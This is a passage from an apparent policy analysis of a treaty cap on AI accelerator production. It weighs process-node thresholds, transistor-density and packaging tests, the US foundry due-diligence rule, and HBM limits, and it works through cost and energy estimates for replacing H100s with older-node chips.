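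## Choosing the process node below which production stays free

A cap could also limit chip production on newer process nodes and leave older nodes free. Exempting 14-nanometre production looks fairly safe for training, because accelerators made that way would need about three times as much electricity as H100s for the same rated speed. Exempting 7-nanometre production is riskier, because Huawei already makes useful accelerators there. A cap based only on the node would also limit chips for phones and cars, so a second test would be needed, based on what each finished package contains.

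### Counting chips before they scatter

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors could count those chips before they are spread across thousands of buildings. If each wafer yields 28 working dies, 100,000 H100s come from about 3,600 wafers.

A factory always knows which node it is using but may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can bar a factory from examining a customer's design, and that the design file is a poor guide to speed anyway.

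In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. TSMC knew the node, but to comply with the export rules it also needed to know the real customer. Under a global cap, inspectors would count the dies regardless of who ordered them, so a false name would help a buyer less.

### Node names and physical measures

Nvidia's P100 is a 16-nanometre chip and its successor, the V100, is a 12-nanometre chip, but both have about 25 million transistors per square millimetre. Wccftech lists the H100 as a 4-nanometre chip, while TechPowerUp lists it as a 5-nanometre chip.

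Node names could become even less accurate. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, using two stacked layers of 5-nanometre-class logic. Epoch AI expects the result to be less power-efficient than a true 1.4-nanometre chip, with lower yield and higher cost. Nenni, in *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, thinks the approach makes sense for a company with limited access to smaller transistors, but doubts the 1.4-nanometre label.

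A treaty could use physical measures instead:

| Measure | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Examine a chip under an electron microscope | Depends on which part of the chip the inspector measures |
| EUV use | Look for EUV machines in the factory | SMIC's N+3 is denser without EUV than TSMC's N6 is with it |
| Transistor type | Cut through a chip and look for raised fins instead of flat transistors | Ordinary chips have had fins since about the 16/14-nanometre node |
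| Transistors per package | Multiply density by the total area of the logic dies | Someone has to check what the packaging firm puts together |

Density figures can mislead too. The figure usually given for SMIC's N+3, 113 million transistors per square millimetre, is for its densest logic, while the H100's 98 million is an average over the whole chip, including its sparser parts. Comparing the two would make N+3 look denser than the process used for the H100, when it is less dense.

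The US Bureau of Industry and Security ran into a similar problem with memory. It first defined advanced DRAM as 18-nanometre or below, then replaced that node name with measurements from an industry roadmap. Those measurements were theoretical, and some real 18-nanometre memory fell outside them. In January 2025 the bureau lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre to match what factories made.

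### Four nodes compared

The table compares large accelerators on four nodes. Energy is in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation, calculated from each chip's rated power and speed.

| Node | Based on | Transistors per mm² | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Energy per operation | Chips per H100-equivalent | Four-year cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
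| 28 nm | Extrapolation | 13 million | 56 | 4.5 pJ | 18 | $160,000 |
| 14 nm | V100 (12 nm) | 26 million | 112 | 2.2 pJ | 8.8 | $80,000 |
| 7 nm | A100 | 66 million | 312 | 1.3 pJ | 3.2 | $43,000 |
| 4 nm | H100 | 98 million | 990 | 0.7 pJ | 1 | $23,000 |

Techgage is the source for the V100's speed and 250-watt power rating. The chip is made on a refined version of TSMC's 16-nanometre process, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a 14-nanometre chip.

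The 28-nanometre row is the least certain. Nvidia's last large chips on that node had no matrix-multiplication units, which Del Sozzo and colleagues say first appeared in the V100 in 2017, so those chips' real speed is a poor guide to what the node could do now. The row assumes the V100's design at half the density, with half the speed for the same power. This probably overstates the node's speed, because 28-nanometre chips also ran at lower clock speeds.

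The costs are based on the hosting and electricity prices from the comparison of training costs. A chip with its memory is assumed to cost $3,000 to make on any node, and its share of the server and network is assumed to cost $10,000 for the H100, $5,000 for the A100 and $2,500 for the others. Matching one H100 with 14-nanometre chips would cost about $53,000 even if the chips themselves were free.

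Under a cap, buyers would pay far more for an H100 than it costs to make. The 14-nanometre chips would become the cheaper choice once an H100 sold for about $60,000, or a B300 for about $147,000, which is 3.7 times its late-2026 price. This assumes equal utilisation, but in training the older chips would probably do worse, because 20 of them would have to share the work of one B300.

The table may also overstate the handicap of older nodes, because chip design has improved along with manufacturing. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 but is 8.8 times as fast, so each transistor does 2.3 times as much work. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture* rates each H100 matrix unit at 7.5 times the performance of a V100 matrix unit. A designer could use many of the same ideas on an old node. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about as much logic silicon as the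 A100 and is 1.6 times as fast, though SMIC also makes it on a denser process than the A100's.

### Matching 100,000 H100s with 14-nanometre chips

Suppose a company wants to match the combined rated speed of 100,000 H100s with chips like the V100. To lose less silicon to defects, it builds each chip from two 400-square-millimetre dies, as Huawei does. A mature process might have 0.1 defects per square centimetre, in which case 67 per cent of the dies would work.

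chips: 100,000 × 990 ÷ 112 = 884,000

working chips per wafer: 143 dies × 0.67 ÷ 2 = 48

wafers: 884,000 ÷ 48 = 18,400

power, with cooling and servers: 884,000 × 250 watts × 1.5 = 331 megawatts

The H100s would need 105 megawatts. With both fleets running 80 per cent of the time, the 14-nanometre chips would use 2.3 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 0.7 for the H100s. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $186 million instead of $59 million.

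SMIC can process three times that many wafers in a month on its 7-nanometre lines alone, so wafers would not be the main obstacle. Electricity becomes a serious limit at a larger scale. Halving Nvidia's 2026 output would remove about 7.7 million H100s' worth of training capacity. Replacing all of it with these chips would take 1.4 million wafers and 25 gigawatts, compared with about 6 gigawatts for the B300s that the cap removed.

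If a modern design doubled the speed of each chip, matching 100,000 H100s would take 442,000 chips, made from 9,200 wafers. Electricity use would fall less sharply than the chip count, because a faster chip draws more power. At an assumed 400 watts per chip, the fleet would still need 265 megawatts.

Running finished models on older chips is easier than training new ones. The V100 reads its memory at 900 gigabytes per second, so 372,000 of them would match the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s and would need only 140 megawatts. Leaving 14-nanometre production uncapped would therefore let more inference than training escape the cap, provided manufacturers could get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the chips.

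### What became of the American lines

In October 2022 the United States restricted support for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below. The current definition also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever its node is called. SMIC has since put its N+3 process into mass production, so the restrictions made advanced production harder without preventing it.

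The foundry rule of January 2025 uses the same line for a different purpose. It makes chip factories and packaging firms presume that any logic chip at or below 16/14 nanometres is a restricted data-centre chip. As issued, the rule gave them three ways to show otherwise:

- A designer that the US government had approved or authorised could vouch for the chip's performance.
- The factory could package the chip itself, outside China, and confirm that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
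- An approved packaging firm could confirm the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An earlier warning sign had applied only above 50 billion, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that smaller chips could also exceed its performance limits.

A factory estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the area of the dies. At N+3's density of 113 million per square millimetre, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has about 15 billion transistors and passes. The Ascend 950's two dies have about 90 billion and fail. The 14-nanometre chip in the example would also pass, with about 21 billion. The estimate is usually too high, so in borderline cases the factory may count from the design file instead.

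The rule is still in force, with changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. In November, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the change can also depend on where the designer's parent company is headquartered.

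The Korean newspaper ETNews reported that the November change sharply narrowed the route through approved packaging firms, which worried Samsung's chipmaking business and Korean packagers. Enforcement may be weaker than the rule's text suggests. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce the checks on chipmakers' customers.

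### A line at 5, 7 or 14 nanometres

| Newest node left free | Accelerators that stay free | Other products that the cap would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm (line at 5 nm) | Ascend 950, A100 | New phones, laptops and gaming cards |
| 14 nm (line at 7 nm) | V100 | Also older phones, game consoles and many car chips |
| 28 nm (line at 14 nm) | Only very slow ones | Also much networking, television and industrial equipment |

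A limit at 5 nanometres leaves the largest gap. In the high estimate of leakage, half of the training capacity that buyers recovered came from four million extra accelerators made on older nodes. A limit at 7 nanometres would remove most of that capacity, but it would have to specify transistor density, because people describe SMIC's N+3 as both a 5- and a 7-nanometre process. A treaty limit of 120 million transistors per square millimetre would leave N+3 free but cover SMIC's next process, at about 137 million.

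Many other products are made at these nodes. Huawei's Ascend 950s need about 53,000 wafers in 2026, or 7 per cent of what SMIC could process in a year at 7 nanometres and below. If the cap limited all of that capacity, it would affect about 13 wafers of phone processors and other chips for every wafer of Ascends.

Moving the line to 14 nanometres would affect far more companies for a small gain, since V100-class chips are already expensive to run. The foundry rule gives an idea of the administrative work, as its first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Boeing, Honeywell, Nokia and Sony. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, points out that the government could block exports of a chip far too slow to need a licence if the chip's maker could not get an acceptable guarantee of its performance.

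The American approach of combining node and transistor count avoids much of this. A cap on packages with more than 30 billion transistors at 7 nanometres or below would apply to the Ascend 950 but exempt most phone processors. It would need lower limits for groups of chips sold together, because otherwise a designer could split one large accelerator into several small packages.

### Stacking 14-nanometre logic on memory

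Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued in November 2025 that 14-nanometre logic could perform as well as Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes* translates his speech, in which he also promised 85 per cent less energy use and 57 per cent of the cost of conventional designs. If he were right, a threshold at 7 nanometres would leave a serious gap, because 14-nanometre chips would stay uncapped.

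Chip designers can use hybrid bonding to attach memory directly to the logic die. TrendForce (2025) describes this method as a way to reduce the movement of data. In an ordinary accelerator, data enters the logic die through its edges. Doubling the die's width and height quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edges. Memory above or below the die can connect across its whole face, so bandwidth can grow as fast as arithmetic capacity.

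That helps decode much more than training. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the chip's speed as 120 trillion operations per second. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, the chip is an eighth as fast as the H100 and almost as fast as the V100. Wei's proposed supercomputer, with 10²¹ operations per second, would need 8.3 million of these chips, or about a million H100s.

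The energy figure is also hard to believe for training. Cutting the V100's 2.2 picojoules by 85 per cent would leave 0.33 picojoules, less than half the H100's figure. Shorter connections reduce the energy used to move data, but the 14-nanometre transistors still use as much energy for arithmetic. The saving is more plausible for decode, which uses much of its energy reading memory.

Tom's Hardware calls the design hypothetical and sees no evidence that it exists. Wei had earlier called the goals of China's "Made in China 2025" programme unachievable, so he is not simply a promoter of Chinese industry. But heat could be a problem in a large stack, and Nvidia's suppliers also plan to put memory on top of logic, so any advantage over 4-nanometre chips might not last.

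### Packaging and HBM

HBM and advanced packaging may be better places to set the limit because few phones, cars or televisions use either. A limit there would apply to accelerators made on every node without rationing ordinary logic chips.

A limit on HBM would restrict chips made on old nodes especially tightly. The 100,000 H100s in the example use 500,000 stacks of HBM. Chips like the V100 carry four stacks each, so those stacks would equip only 125,000 of them, with the combined speed of 14,000 H100s. A designer could use one modern stack per chip instead, but 500,000 such chips would still have only 57 per cent of the H100s' combined speed.

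Inspectors could recognise HBM by its structure. The American definition of advanced DRAM includes any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked dies. A treaty should also include memory bonded directly to logic, because a rule written only for HBM would not cover Wei's design.

Packaging is also the stage at which someone can count all the transistors in the finished product. A customer could order small dies that each pass the test and have another company combine them. But ordinary packaging is a large industry, and the foundry rule's first list had 24 approved firms. Inspectors would have an easier job focusing on the few firms that can attach HBM or bond logic to memory.

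Hybrid bonding machines are another thing to monitor, at least for now. Epoch AI names the Dutch company Besi as the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies to a wafer. China can still import them, and its share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. The Chinese company Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so a cap that relied on foreign machines could weaken within a few years.

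A cap defined by packaging and HBM would still not cover the RTX 5090 and probably not the Ascend 950PR, unless it also used the transistor test. That test would cover some large laptop chips too, such as Apple's M3 Max, which has 92 billion transistors.
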